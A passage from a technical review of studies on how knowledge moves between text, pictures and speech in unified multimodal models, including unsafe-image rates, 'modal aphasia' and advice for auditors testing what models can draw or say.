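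When the model reasons first, reasoning accuracy measures how often the new answer appears anywhere in what it writes, so even "the tomato is not blue" would count. For pictures, the measure is visual question answering (VQA) accuracy. A large vision-language model checks whether each picture meets a written criterion, such as that the tomato must be blue. Unlike the captioner in UniSandbox, this judge is given the expected answer, which could make it too likely to pass ambiguous pictures.

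The results with PMET, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model | Correct in text | Correct in pictures, directly | Stated in the reasoning | Correct in pictures, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.2 | 9.7 | 53.6 | 28.3 |
| BLIP3-o | 76.3 | 18.5 | 53.2 | 19.3 |
| OmniGen2 | 76.2 | 11.4 | 52.0 | 16.0 |

The percentages in the Ovis-U1 row fit a pool of 2,966 requests, made up of the 2,007 relations and 959 direct requests about attributes. If that is the pool, 2,141 edits worked in text, and the new fact appeared in 288 pictures when the model drew directly and in 840 when it reasoned first.

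It is tempting to divide 288 by 2,141 and conclude that about 13% of the learned facts crossed into pictures. But the rates are not nested. Gao and colleagues calculated each one over all the requests, and a picture could pass even if the same edit had failed in text. That could happen through luck, a mistake by the judge or an overly strict text check. The number of edits that passed both tests must lie between

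max(0, 2,141 + 288 − 2,966) = 0

and

min(2,141, 288) = 288

so the share of successful text edits that also appeared in pictures could be anything from 0 to 13.5%. The true figure is probably nearer the top of that range, but the published averages cannot show it. A tester can avoid the problem by recording the text result and the picture result for each fact side by side. If facts that failed in text turn up in pictures about as often as facts that passed, the pictures owe little to the edit.

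Reasoning raised the overall picture score in all nine combinations of model and editing method, but the gains varied widely. With PMET, BLIP3-o's overall score rose by less than one point, and its score on relations fell from 21.0% to 20.8%. Ovis-U1's score nearly tripled.

For attributes, UniKE adds harder requests that put the object in a realistic scene, then in a scene with several other things, and finally replace it with something made from it, such as sauce from the blue tomato. Moving from the plain request to the realistic scene cut text efficacy by roughly 70% on average, even though the prompt still named the object and the attribute. Many edits worked only with wording close to the original. When the model reasoned first, the share of answers it stated fell by only about a tenth at that step and by about a quarter for derived products, while its success in pictures fell by 35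 to 40% on the harder requests. So some apparent failures to carry a fact from text to pictures are failures to recall it under new wording, which a text check with a single fixed phrasing will miss.

The kind of fact also mattered. Size was the easiest attribute, probably because every such prompt includes another object for comparison. Shape was the hardest because image generators are poor at exact geometry. Among relations, occupation did best because uniforms and tools are easy to draw and recognise. Facts about who created something did badly because a picture rarely shows this. Facts with an obvious visible sign are therefore the best choice for measuring transfer with as little interference from drawing skill as possible.

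### What the edit does to the conditioning signal

Gao and colleagues then measured how far an edit changes the conditioning signal. They ran the same neutral prompt through the edited and unedited versions of each model and compared the resulting lists of numbers:

Δ(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. At the language model's output, the researchers calculated this for each token and averaged the results. They also measured the overall size of the change relative to the original signal. At the generator's input, they averaged all the tokens into one list before comparing, because reasoning makes the signal longer, so its tokens no longer line up. The figures below come from 100 edits with PMET.

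| Model | Change in direction at the language model's output | Relative size of that change | Distance at the generator, direct | Distance at the generator, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 0.003 | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.154 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.038 | 0.262 | 0.018 | 0.092 |
| BLIP3-o | 0.139 | 0.527 | 0.031 | 0.064 |

In direct generation, the averaged signal hardly moved in any of the models. Reasoning multiplied the distance it moved by 8.6 for Ovis-U1, 5.1 for OmniGen2 and 2.1 for BLIP3-o. Their picture scores improved in the same order, by 18.6, 4.6 and 0.8 percentage points. This would be expected if a weak signal were the problem, although with three models the orders would match by chance one time in six. Gao and colleagues attribute BLIP3-o's small gain partly to its fixed number of learned queries, which give a long explanation no more room than a short prompt.

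Adding any paragraph to the prompt would shift the signal, whether or not the paragraph contained the new fact, so the distances do not show what caused the shift. A tester could check this by having the unedited model write its own reasoning and measuring the shift that reasoning produces.

For Ovis-U1, Gao and colleagues point to the link between the language model and the generator, where a fixed matrix compresses 4,096 numbers per token into 1,536. On average, a change in a random direction would keep 37.5% (1,536/4,096) of its squared size. The PMET edits kept 34.8%, so the matrix preserves them no better than noise. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Ovis-U1 already had the smallest change of the three models before the matrix. The relative size of the change was 0.078 there, and Gao and colleagues report 0.077 at the generator's input. If those figures are comparable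 (they may come from different editing methods), the matrix weakened the edit no more than it weakened the rest of the signal. The edits may have had little effect on the language model's last layers. The researchers could rule out that the change fades inside the generator, since its size varied by only about 2% from one block to the next.

### More understanding and more unsafe pictures

Judging from these experiments, text knowledge only weakly influences pictures. A March 2026 comparison by Leng and colleagues seems to contradict this. They gave 1,184 prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures to five unified models (BAGEL, Janus, Janus-Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U) and two diffusion models (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version). Each model generated ten pictures per prompt, 82,880 in all, with external filters switched off. A prompt's unsafe score was the share of its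 ten pictures that OpenAI's Moderation API flagged. On a sample of 400 pictures, the API's results matched human labels 89.2% of the time.

The unified models generally scored higher. On 30 long, descriptive prompts, the diffusion models averaged 0.280 and 0.200, while the unified models ranged from 0.300 for TokenFlow to 0.613 for Janus-Pro.

Damaged pictures from the diffusion models, such as meaningless pixels or scraps of text, were part of the reason. Leng and colleagues counted them in a separate sample of 50 unsafe prompts with complicated wording, for which they also wrote harmless versions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged pictures for 80.0% of the unsafe versions and 75.5% of the harmless ones, and Turbo did so for 66.0% and 66.5%. No unified model exceeded 5.5% on either. A built-in reaction to unsafe words cannot explain the damage, since it occurred about as often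 with the harmless versions. The Moderation API marked 99.4% of the damaged pictures from unsafe prompts as safe.

A translation experiment also pointed to comprehension. When the researchers translated the 30 long prompts into Chinese, both diffusion models scored zero because their pictures were damaged or unrelated to the request. Janus, Janus-Pro and VILA-U still scored between 0.18 and 0.24. Janus-Pro had scored 0.613 in English, so the unified models also seem to have understood the prompts less well in Chinese.

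Differences in training data are a serious rival explanation, which Leng and colleagues do not rule out. If a developer removes violent or sexual pictures from the training set, the model will draw fewer of them, however well it understands a request. TokenFlow looks like such a case. It produced no damaged pictures for the unsafe prompts in the 50-prompt sample, yet it had the lowest score of the unified models on the long prompts, and the researchers found it could not produce explicit images.

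Unified models do not always score higher than diffusion models. Leng and colleagues repeated the scoring with a second classifier, which agreed with humans less often (73.5%), and added another diffusion model, FLUX.1-schnell. On the 30 shorter prompts on which the long set was based, FLUX.1-schnell scored 0.490, above the unified models Janus (0.390) and TokenFlow (0.397). The unified models still scored higher in most of the other comparisons. FLUX.1-schnell's result suggests that the particular model and its training data matter as well as the type of design.

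Damaged pictures can even change the ranking. On prompts taken from the internet forum 4chan, the second classifier gave Turbo a score of 0.076 and BAGEL 0.106. If the damage rates from the 50-prompt sample held for the whole set and damaged pictures never counted as unsafe, the unsafe rate among intact pictures would be 0.076/0.34, or about 0.22, for Turbo and 0.106/0.955, or about 0.11, for BAGEL. This correction is probably too large, because the researchers picked that sample for its complicated language, but it shows why testers should report damaged pictures separately and not count them as safe.

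To separate the effect of comprehension from that of image data, researchers would need to keep the pictures fixed and vary only the language training. Meta's study, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, came close. It added text to a fixed amount of vision data and found that pictures matched their prompts better. In another experiment, it started from a basic language model, fixed the amount of image-generation training and added training in understanding pictures, which also markedly improved the pictures the model drew. Neither experiment involved unsafe content, but both support the view that comprehension affects what a model draws, and that differences in image data are unlikely to account for everything Leng and colleagues found.

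### Why familiar knowledge crosses more easily

The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. Most of the unsafe prompts described what the picture should show, sometimes in slang or roundabout language, so the model had to understand the request. The UniSandbox and UniKE prompts left out the decisive fact, so the model had to supply it. Understanding a sentence about a thistle is easier than recalling that the thistle is now the flower for Mother's Day.

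The generator is also better prepared to draw familiar ideas than facts added later. During training, the generator, or the connector in front of it, adapts to the signals that the language model produces for common ideas, so the signal for "carnation" comes to produce the right petals. A fact added later changes the language model slightly, but the generator isn't trained to interpret that change. This is an inference from how the systems work, and these experiments did not test it directly. It would explain why writing the fact out helps so much, since the word "thistle" produces a signal that the generator has already learned to use.

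The depth of learning differs as well. A language model may have been trained on thousands of sentences linking carnations to Mother's Day, whereas each UniSandbox character came with 40 question-and-answer pairs. UniKE's edits were narrower still, since text efficacy fell when the wording changed. A tester could look for this effect by teaching the same invented fact through increasingly varied text, such as stories, letters and encyclopedia entries, and recording the picture score each time. If the score rises, the weak transfer came at least partly from shallow learning.

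A poor score on new facts does not rule out leakage of older knowledge, because a model that fails to draw a newly injected fact, such as the thistle, may still draw much of what its language part learned from text in pretraining. Injected facts are best for proving where knowledge came from. Harmless facts that the model already knows, such as the carnation, better indicate how often ordinary knowledge reaches pictures, though the generator may have learned some of them from captions. A full safety assessment needs both kinds. It also needs a separate test of the opposite direction, because *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) found that knowledge learned from pictures only partly reaches written answers.

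### Products that reason before they draw

Tests that send a bare prompt to an image model can miss much of what a finished product can draw. BAGEL and Ovis-U1 both showed this with newly taught facts, and it also happens with familiar ones. On WISE, the benchmark of indirect prompts, the unified model *InternVL-U* (2026) raised its score from 0.46 to 0.58 when it reasoned in writing first.

The effect is large in current commercial systems too. *WorldCast* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve image and video systems on 320 tasks that involve drawing successive stages of a process, such as assembling an object or solving a puzzle. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 42.8 out of 100 in its normal setup and 61.2 when OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra guided it in text. On tasks about logic and rules, its score rose from 41.4 to 66.9. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5, also run with GPT-6 Astra,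 scored 72.8.

BAGEL scored 6.8 on the same tasks and Qwen-Image scored 5.6. UniSandbox used both models, so its low transfer scores describe systems that are now far behind the best products and are a poor basis for predicting what a current product would do with an invented fact. But a better language model does not always help. When Yan and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra in front of the older GPT-Image-2, the overall score rose only marginally.

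Some products also check their own pictures. Yan and colleagues built a version in which the language model inspected each picture and could revise it, which raised the score of GPT-Image-2.5 from 72.8 to 80.2 and that of the guided Nano Banana Pro from 61.2 to 72.5. A test that collects one picture per prompt does not include this step. If the language model chose "carnation" but the first picture shows a daisy, a system that checks its pictures may detect the mistake and try again.

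*GenOlympiad* (2026), another recent benchmark for leading image models, gives some idea of where written guidance helps. When a language model rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, scores rose significantly on tasks involving hidden computation and on the accuracy of text in the picture, but spatial and three-dimensional reasoning improved very little. The gain in text accuracy matters for leakage because labelled diagrams need accurate text.

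*GenOlympiad* also ranks Nano Banana Pro above GPT-Image-2.5, while WorldCast ranks them in the opposite order. The tasks are different, so the comparison is loose, but some of the reversal may be due to WorldCast's use of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-Image-2.5. Test reports should name the language model, the reasoning setting and any step that revises the pictures, as well as the image model, because the rest of the setup can change the result by many points.

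None of these newer benchmarks teaches the system an invented fact, so the gains they measure could come from the language model supplying missing knowledge or simply from clearer descriptions of what to draw. Developers could find out which is true of their own products by teaching the language model invented facts and then testing the whole system as users would receive it. Outsiders can partly test this by stating rules in the prompt, as in UniSandbox's symbol tasks.

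In either case, the tester should run the product both with reasoning off and at its highest reasoning setting, and keep any intermediate text the system makes available. The tester should look most closely at pictures that show the fact when neither the user's prompt nor the intermediate text mentions it, because a text filter would have had nothing to catch.

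## Testing whether text questions reveal what a model can draw

An auditor may be tempted to ask a model what something looks like and take a wrong answer as a sign that the model can't draw it. Collecting and judging pictures is slow, whereas an auditor can put thousands of text questions to a model in an afternoon and mark most of the answers automatically. Plenty of text tests for dangerous knowledge already exist. Asking in words also avoids making the harmful picture itself, which can distress reviewers and is sometimes illegal.

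That would be a fair inference if text and pictures drew on the same knowledge equally well. The experiments with invented characters and altered facts give reason to doubt this, since models often failed to draw things they could state. The opposite failure, modal aphasia, in which a model can draw something it fails to describe, is worse for an auditor because the model would pass a text test as harmless.

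### Nine film posters

Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Modal Aphasia* and first tested for it in ChatGPT-5. In August 2025, they asked the model to draw each of nine famous, detailed film posters from memory. In a separate conversation with no pictures or web search, they asked it to describe the same poster accurately.

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.1, compared the results with the real posters and drew up one list of requirements per poster that applied to both the picture and the description. The researchers repeated the marking three times and checked it by hand. On the poster for the second Harry Potter film, for example, Harry holds a sword, but the description gave him a lit wand and added Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, none of whom are on the poster.

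On average, the descriptions failed about 45% of the requirements and the pictures about 6%. Roughly three quarters of the errors in the descriptions were wrong or invented details, and the rest were omissions. The descriptions were fluent and specific, so an auditor without the poster would have had little reason to distrust them.

The marking put the descriptions at a disadvantage, because the researchers turned each major invented detail they found into a requirement that it be absent, such as "Snape is *not* present". All of these details came from descriptions, so the descriptions were almost bound to fail those requirements. In the published counts for one marking run, 21 of the 143 requirements were of this kind. On the other 122, the descriptions failed 43 (35%) and the pictures failed 6 (5%), so most of the gap remains. The pictures had another small advantage, because when ChatGPT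 offered several versions the researchers kept the most accurate one.

A bigger limitation is that this part of the study covers only one product. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Grok 3 and Grok 4 could not reproduce the posters well enough to be included. OpenAI has not published how ChatGPT-5 draws. If a separate generator with its own knowledge makes the pictures, it is not very surprising that the language model can't describe them. Aerni and colleagues think a shared representation is more likely, partly because the product edits images accurately across several messages, but this is an informed guess. OpenAI has also released much newer models since, so the percentages are weak evidence about its current products.

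### Invented faces and invented words

Because of this secrecy, the researchers switched to two open models, Janus-Pro with 7 billion parameters and Harmon with 1.5 billion. They made 600 portraits of fictional people, one for every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessories, and gave each a random name. They then fine-tuned the models to draw the right portrait from the name alone.

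Both models learned to do this accurately. The researchers then asked multiple-choice questions about the same people, such as which eye colour a named person has. Accuracy was about a third of what it had been in the pictures and barely above guessing, which would give

(1/4 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/5) / 4 ≈ 20%

The multiple-choice format favoured text, since a model that can't describe a face may still guess the right option. The attributes a model drew best also didn't tend to be the ones it described best.

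Harmon is poor at text in general, which could explain its wrong answers. To test this, the researchers replaced the name in the question with a description of the face, giving the attribute values in German. Harmon did clearly better than guessing on these questions, so weak language skills can't fully explain its failure.

A model might have memorised each portrait whole, without learning what its parts mean. The next experiment tested this with 840 abstract images that combined six colours, five patterns, four positions and seven shapes. Each of these features had its own made-up name, so "pectatinul" might stand for a particular colour. The models trained on 672 of the images and then drew the other 168 combinations from their names. Both models did this with high accuracy, so they must have learned which visual feature each name referred to.

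The models still could not translate the made-up words. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right position in about 97% of its pictures, but when asked in text which position a word meant, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. It did best on words for shapes, at around 23% compared with 14% for guessing. Ordinary image-processing software could grade these simple pictures, so errors by an AI judge can't explain the result.

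During all this fine-tuning, the researchers changed only the weights of the language backbone and froze everything else, including the parts that turn the model's output into pixels. The new faces therefore weren't stored in a component that only draws. The weights that stored them also produced the wrong text answers. Evidently, a text question can fail to elicit knowledge held in shared weights, perhaps because the model retrieves it only when producing an image. An auditor can't skip the picture test just because one network handles both modalities.

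The training was far less varied than ordinary pretraining, though. The names appeared only in requests for pictures, and the test then used them in a different kind of question. This change of format may explain some of the failure.

### Measuring the gap with 350 invented facts

An October 2026 study by researchers at Tsinghua University and the company Z.AI, *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, addresses part of that objection. The researchers used a method called Knowledge Transfer Probing to teach models 350 invented facts, 50 in each of seven categories, through pictures alone. One fact is that a player called Arvenbrock wears a number 10 jersey. In training, they prompted the model for a picture of Arvenbrock's jersey without mentioning the number, which appeared only in the picture. Each fact had about 25 pictures in different settings. The researchers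 also trained the models on 10,000 unrelated text questions to make the question format familiar.

They then tested each fact in both modalities. Textual accessibility is the share of facts that the model states correctly when asked in text, with no picture supplied. Visual accessibility is the share that appear correctly when the model draws the subject from a prompt that leaves the fact out. For N facts,

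A_text = (number answered correctly in text) / N

A_vis = (number drawn correctly) / N

and the accessibility gap is the difference,

Δ = A_vis − A_text

A positive gap means the model can draw more of the facts than it can state. These are the results, in per cent, for SenseNova-U1, a model that works directly on pixels without a separate image encoder.

| What the model had to know | Guessing | Correct in text | Correct in pictures | Gap |
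|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on a jersey | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Title of a book | 0 | 0 | 78 | 78 |
| Shape of a badge | 20 | 20 | 98 | 78 |
| Larger country on a map | 50 | 68 | 98 | 30 |
| Colour of a font | 16.7 | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| Number of objects in a collection | 25 | 32 | 34 | 2 |
| Arrangement of stripes on a flag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 16.0 | 20.0 | 61.1 | 41.1 |

SenseNova-U1 drew 214 of the 350 facts correctly and stated 70 correctly in text. Guessing would have produced about 56 correct answers, so only about 14 of the 70 are evidence that any knowledge transferred from pictures to text, and most of those come from the question about countries. The other two models did worse in text than guessing would have. BAGEL drew 31.4% of the facts correctly and stated 8.9%, while Z.AI's own GLM-Omni drew 54.0% and stated 14.6%.

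The jersey numbers show the gap most clearly. SenseNova-U1 drew 44 of the 50 correctly but could not state any of them. Luck plays almost no part because there are a hundred possible numbers, and the judge required an exact match in both modalities. For book titles, the judge accepted up to three wrong letters in a picture but none in a written answer, so that gap may be slightly too large. The gap for flags is zero because the model could neither draw nor describe them, so a small gap alone does not show that text questions reveal what a model can draw.

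The comparison still favours pictures because the drawing prompts came from the training set, whereas the questions about the facts were new to the model. A fairer version would use new wording for both.

### Teaching a model to say what it can draw

The researchers then tried to close the gap. They gave the models extra training on half of the facts and tested them on the other half. In textual alignment, the extra training consisted of written questions and answers. Interleaved alignment added responses in which the model draws a picture, comments on what it shows and then answers. The test still used plain text questions about facts that the model had been shown only in pictures. They also tried letting the models with interleaved training draw before answering. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

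| Model | No alignment | Textual alignment | Interleaved alignment | Interleaved, drawing before answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 8.9 | 15.4 | 17.1 | 20.6 |
| GLM-Omni | 14.6 | 12.6 | 26.9 | 41.1 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 28.6 | 34.9 |

Guessing would score 16%, and against that baseline textual alignment clearly helped only SenseNova-U1. BAGEL's score rose only to the guessing rate, possibly because it had learned which answers were plausible. Interleaved alignment helped GLM-Omni considerably, but for SenseNova-U1 it produced only one more correct answer out of 175 than textual alignment did. Small differences between the scores with and without alignment mean little, because those without alignment cover all 350 facts and the others cover only the held-out half.

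GLM-Omni relied heavily on the drawing practice. Its score fell from 26.9% to 13.7% when the researchers kept the same interleaved examples but stopped training it on the pictures in them.

The improvement was also uneven. GLM-Omni scored 64% on badge shapes with interleaved alignment, up from 12% with textual alignment, and 40% on flags, up from 0%. But on jersey numbers and book titles, no model could answer any question about the held-out facts after either kind of alignment. Textual alignment had taught the models to answer most questions about the other half of these facts, but not how to retrieve the held-out ones.

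Drawing first helped the models answer correctly for some of the numbers. Asked in text about the jersey of a player called Dulmark, SenseNova-U1 answered 69. When it drew the jersey first, it drew the correct number, 31, and read it off the picture. Across all jersey numbers, the three models' accuracy rose from zero to between 4% and 36%. Aerni and colleagues had similarly told ChatGPT-5 to visualise each poster before describing it. That made little difference, but the model could not produce an actual picture as part of its reasoning, so it had no image to read from.

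The most useful figure for an auditor in Knowledge Transfer Probing is the share of facts a model can draw but not state in text. Even after interleaved alignment, SenseNova-U1 could state only 44% of the held-out facts it drew correctly, BAGEL 33%, and GLM-Omni 31%. A text-only audit would therefore have missed 56% to 69% of the held-out facts these models could draw.

### Why the words are missing

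One likely cause is that few texts describe what the pictures show. Web pages often put a film's title next to its poster, but they rarely say where each character stands. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, found some support for this. They taught a model to name 100 invented people from either photographs or written descriptions, then tested it with the other kind of input. Recall was worse across modalities, and although larger models did better overall, they lost a similar share of their recall when the input type changed. Adding captioned pictures of other invented people in the same style narrowed the gap, but adding ordinary captioned photographs did not. The study tested recognition of people, so it applies only indirectly to drawing them. The jersey numbers also show that well-matched examples are not always enough.

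If missing descriptions are the cause, text questions should miss much less of what people commonly write about. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, provide figures that allow a check. Their benchmark has 646 questions that a model can answer in either text or a picture. On general world knowledge, BAGEL got 88.2% right in text and 58.5% right in pictures, and 52.2% right in both. The share it could draw but not state was therefore

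58.5 − 52.2 = 6.3%

of the questions, or about one in nine of those it drew correctly. Across all eleven unified models in the comparison, the share of world-knowledge questions answered only in pictures ranged from about 1% to 11%. Some of that may be marking error, since the automatic judge disagreed with human markers on 8% of a sample. So for familiar facts a text test misses relatively little, and it more often credits a model with things that it can't draw. The large misses occur with things that a model has seen but rarely read about.

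Modal aphasia resembles the reversal curse, in which a model also has knowledge it can't retrieve on request. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but produced the description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. However, a capable model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a sentence that is in its prompt. Drawing before answering seems to help for the same reason, because it puts the fact in the model's context, so the model doesn't have to recall it in an unpractised form.

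Modal aphasia differs from the reversal curse, which concerns the order of a question. A model with modal aphasia goes from the name to the detail both when it draws and when it describes, and only the form of the answer changes. Reversing the question is therefore unlikely to bring out the missing description.

Recent work on the reversal curse also suggests caution about fixes. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines training methods that let models answer in both directions. Accuracy fell to zero when training gave the models no practice at predicting the missing name. Inside the successful models, the two directions looked like separate entries, and tests found no simple link between them. If pictures and words behave the same way, a model that learns to describe some of what it draws may only have gained a second copy of those facts. This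 is only an analogy, but it fits the jersey results, where alignment taught the answers for one half and none for the other.

### What to do in an audit

Auditors should never treat a wrong answer in text as evidence that a model can't draw something. A right answer is still a useful warning, because the model has the knowledge and might manage to draw it. Auditors can therefore use text questions to add topics to their list of concerns, but they have to ask for pictures to rule a topic out. In a small refusal experiment, Aerni and colleagues also found that the mismatch between text answers and drawing ability can weaken a safeguard trained only on text.

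An auditor can use harmless proxies to measure how much text questions miss in a particular model. A good proxy has the same visual form as the content of concern. If the concern is assembly diagrams, the proxy could be an invented cake with six coloured layers in a fixed order. There are 720 possible orders, so the model is very unlikely to guess the right one. An auditor with access to the weights can fine-tune a copy of the model on pictures of many such cakes, captioned with each cake's name but not its layers.

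The auditor then asks the model to draw each cake and, in a new conversation, to describe the order of its layers in words. Both tests should use fresh wording and allow the same number of attempts. The text test should include several kinds of question, because a failure that disappears with different phrasing is not modal aphasia. An untouched copy of the model should fail both tests. If the trained copy can't draw the cakes at all, as SenseNova-U1 couldn't draw the flags, the proxy is too hard and the auditor needs a simpler one.

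The result to report is the miss rate:

miss rate = (drawn correctly but not stated) / (drawn correctly)

If a model draws 60 of 100 cakes correctly and states the layers for 24 of those 60, the miss rate is 36/60, or 60%. Calculating this rate requires recording both results for every cake, as with the altered facts. Even if the model draws 50 cakes correctly and states the layers of all 50, the sample is small enough that the true miss rate could be as high as about 6% (roughly 3/50, at 95% confidence).

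Outsiders can't fine-tune a closed product, but they can test it with widely seen pictures that few people have described in detail. Aerni and colleagues suggest album covers, video game characters and sports club logos. Out-of-copyright posters and botanical plates may work better, because a product is less likely to refuse to draw them. Auditors should record any refusals separately from failed drawings.

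A low miss rate on proxies does not guarantee a low miss rate on the dangerous topic, which the model may have learned from a different mix of pictures and text. The auditor still needs to have the model draw pictures for that topic, starting with harmless subjects close to it and leaving anything more sensitive to specialists in a controlled setting. A separate vision model that isn't told the expected answer can read many of the pictures, while people check a sample of its results against the pictures.

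## Testing whether text knowledge comes out as speech, music or video

A model that has learned from text that the thistle is the flower for Mother's Day might say "thistle" aloud as well as draw one. Checking a spoken answer looks easier than judging a picture, because software can transcribe the answer and search for the right word. But "speech" tests measure several different things. In some, the question is spoken and the answer is often written, which tests whether the model can use its knowledge when the question arrives as sound. Others require a spoken answer, which tests whether the knowledge comes out as speech. Others have the model generate non-speech sound, such as music or street noise, which tests whether the knowledge comes out without words.

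Leakage into audio output can occur in spoken answers and in generated non-speech sound. Asking questions by voice changes only the input, but it can distort the results of tests on output. If a model misunderstands a spoken question, its spoken answer will be wrong however well it speaks.

### When the question is spoken

An October 2026 experiment shows how large this distortion can be. Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Speech Access After Text Updates with Frozen Affine Fields*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni on written questions and answers covering 14,267 facts. The model then gave exactly the right answer 91.9% of the time when the questions were typed, but only 15.2% of the time when a synthetic voice asked them. In one case, it named Topeka as the capital of Kansas when the question was typed and Manhattan when it was spoken. This result concerns spoken input, so it is not evidence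 about what the model can say aloud.

The low score also does not mean that the model lacked the other facts. The researchers could use the model's hidden state after a spoken question to pick out the matching typed question from 600 candidates about half the time, compared with 0.17% by chance. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 facts, adding a learned correction to a single hidden state raised accuracy on spoken questions from 21.9% to 62.2%, although they had fitted the correction without any of the tested facts. A developer who improves how a model processes speech can therefore make text knowledge available by voice without teaching the model anything new. The size of the original gap is less certain, because all the spoken questions used one synthetic voice and the typed questions appear to be the ones from training.

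Other studies find that spoken input causes its own problems. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* that the internal mechanisms one speech model uses to recall facts from text prompts carry over only partly to spoken prompts. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) gave six models the same conversations as transcripts and as speech, in ten languages. Some models that scored similarly on the transcripts scored very differently on the speech.

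Some benchmarks cannot show how much of a model's knowledge it can express in speech, because they vary more than the output format. One dialogue test in *MiMo-Audio* (2025) supplies the earlier conversation as text when answers are written and as speech when they are spoken, so a lower score for spoken answers could come from listening, speaking or both. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) compares voice systems with separate text models chosen for accuracy, so the gap in their scores also includes differences between the models.

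### Answering the same question aloud

To isolate the effect of speaking, a tester has to keep the model and the spoken question the same and change only the form of the answer. Tan, Tao and colleagues did this in *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models* (September 2026) with two open models, Step-Audio-2-mini and Baichuan-Audio-Instruct. Each model answered in a text-only mode and in a mode that alternated between text and speech tokens. In the second mode, the text guided the speech, and the speech tokens became part of the context for the text that followed.

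The researchers scored the text in both modes and called the difference the output-mode gap:

gap = A(text only) − A(internal text while speaking)

The questions were spoken maths problems, 1,402 from Spoken-MQA and 1,319 from GSM8K. A is the percentage of correct answers. The audio was also transcribed and scored separately.

| Model and question set | Text only | Internal text while speaking | Spoken answer |
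|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-2-mini, Spoken-MQA | 75.32 | 32.45 | 28.67 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini, GSM8K | 69.22 | 39.50 | 36.16 |
| Baichuan-Audio-Instruct, Spoken-MQA | 66.26 | 53.85 | 50.14 |
| Baichuan-Audio-Instruct, GSM8K | 58.23 | 47.84 | 43.82 |

On Spoken-MQA, the gap reached 42.9 points for Step-Audio-2-mini and 12.4 for Baichuan-Audio-Instruct. Most of the loss occurred before the answer became sound. Step-Audio-2-mini's accuracy fell by about 47 points in total, with fewer than 4 of those points lost between the internal text and the transcript of the voice. Transcription errors may account for some of that last drop.

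The accuracy a model keeps in speech matters more for leakage than the drop from its text accuracy. On Spoken-MQA, Step-Audio-2-mini's spoken accuracy was 38% of its text-only accuracy, and Baichuan-Audio-Instruct's was 76%. Numerical answers to maths problems are hard to guess, so these models can do in speech much of what they can do in text. But the test measures reasoning, and the developers had trained the models on speech as well as text, so it can't show that a model will say aloud a particular fact it learned only from text.

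Written reasoning had helped models draw, but it made Step-Audio-2-mini less accurate when it spoke. On 1,000 human-recorded questions that did not involve maths, asking for explicit reasoning raised the model's text-only accuracy from 56.8% to 58.6%, but lowered the accuracy of its internal text while speaking from 48.6% to 39.6%. When speaking, the model had to produce its reasoning and speech in a single stream of at most 4,096 tokens, so some long answers may have reached the limit.

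Tan and colleagues then trained the model to match its own text-only behaviour while it spoke. On Spoken-MQA, the accuracy of its internal text rose from 32.45% to 58.92%, while its text-only accuracy hardly changed. The ability was therefore already in the model, and a developer could bring out more of it through ordinary work on voice quality.

Spoken answers improved much less, from 28.67% to 36.16% on Spoken-MQA, and got slightly worse on GSM8K. In one training variant, the internal text was right 60.70% of the time and the spoken answer only 11.20%. A tester who assumes the audio matches the internal text could be badly wrong, so the audio needs its own score.

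*Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main remaining weakness of speech models is on the input side, because newer designs with a separate Thinker and Talker generate text much as a text model does. This is compatible with the output-mode gap that Tan and colleagues measured, since their models mix text and speech tokens in one stream. But Cui and colleagues did not train or test a speech generator, and they note that research on the gap between speech and text usually scores written outputs. Much of that research therefore can't show what a model is able to say aloud.

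### Speaking facts without writing them first

Models that speak without first producing text are the hardest to filter. *MOSS-Speech* (2025) presents one such model, built on the text model Qwen3-8B, and compares its written and spoken answers to the same spoken questions. The questions mostly test general knowledge rather than maths. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers in writing, then in speech.

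| Model | How it speaks | LlamaQA | TriviaQA | WebQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | With text guidance | 74.3 / 65.7 | 45.9 / 43.2 | 39.2 / 38.3 |
| GLM-4-Voice, before fine-tuning | Speech only | 64.7 / 50.7 | 39.1 / 26.5 | 32.2 / 15.9 |
| MOSS-Speech | Speech only | 77.3 / 63.7 | 45.2 / 28.8 | 45.9 / 36.7 |

With text guidance, GLM-4-Voice lost 1 to 9 points when it answered aloud. MOSS-Speech lost 9 to 16 points, but it still answered 28.8% of the TriviaQA questions aloud with no text stream for a filter to read. The two GLM-4-Voice rows come from different stages of training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of text guidance.

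It is also unclear how much of this knowledge came from text alone. MOSS-Speech's training data included about 142,000 hours of synthetic speech made from educational web pages, so the model may have learned some of the answers from sound.

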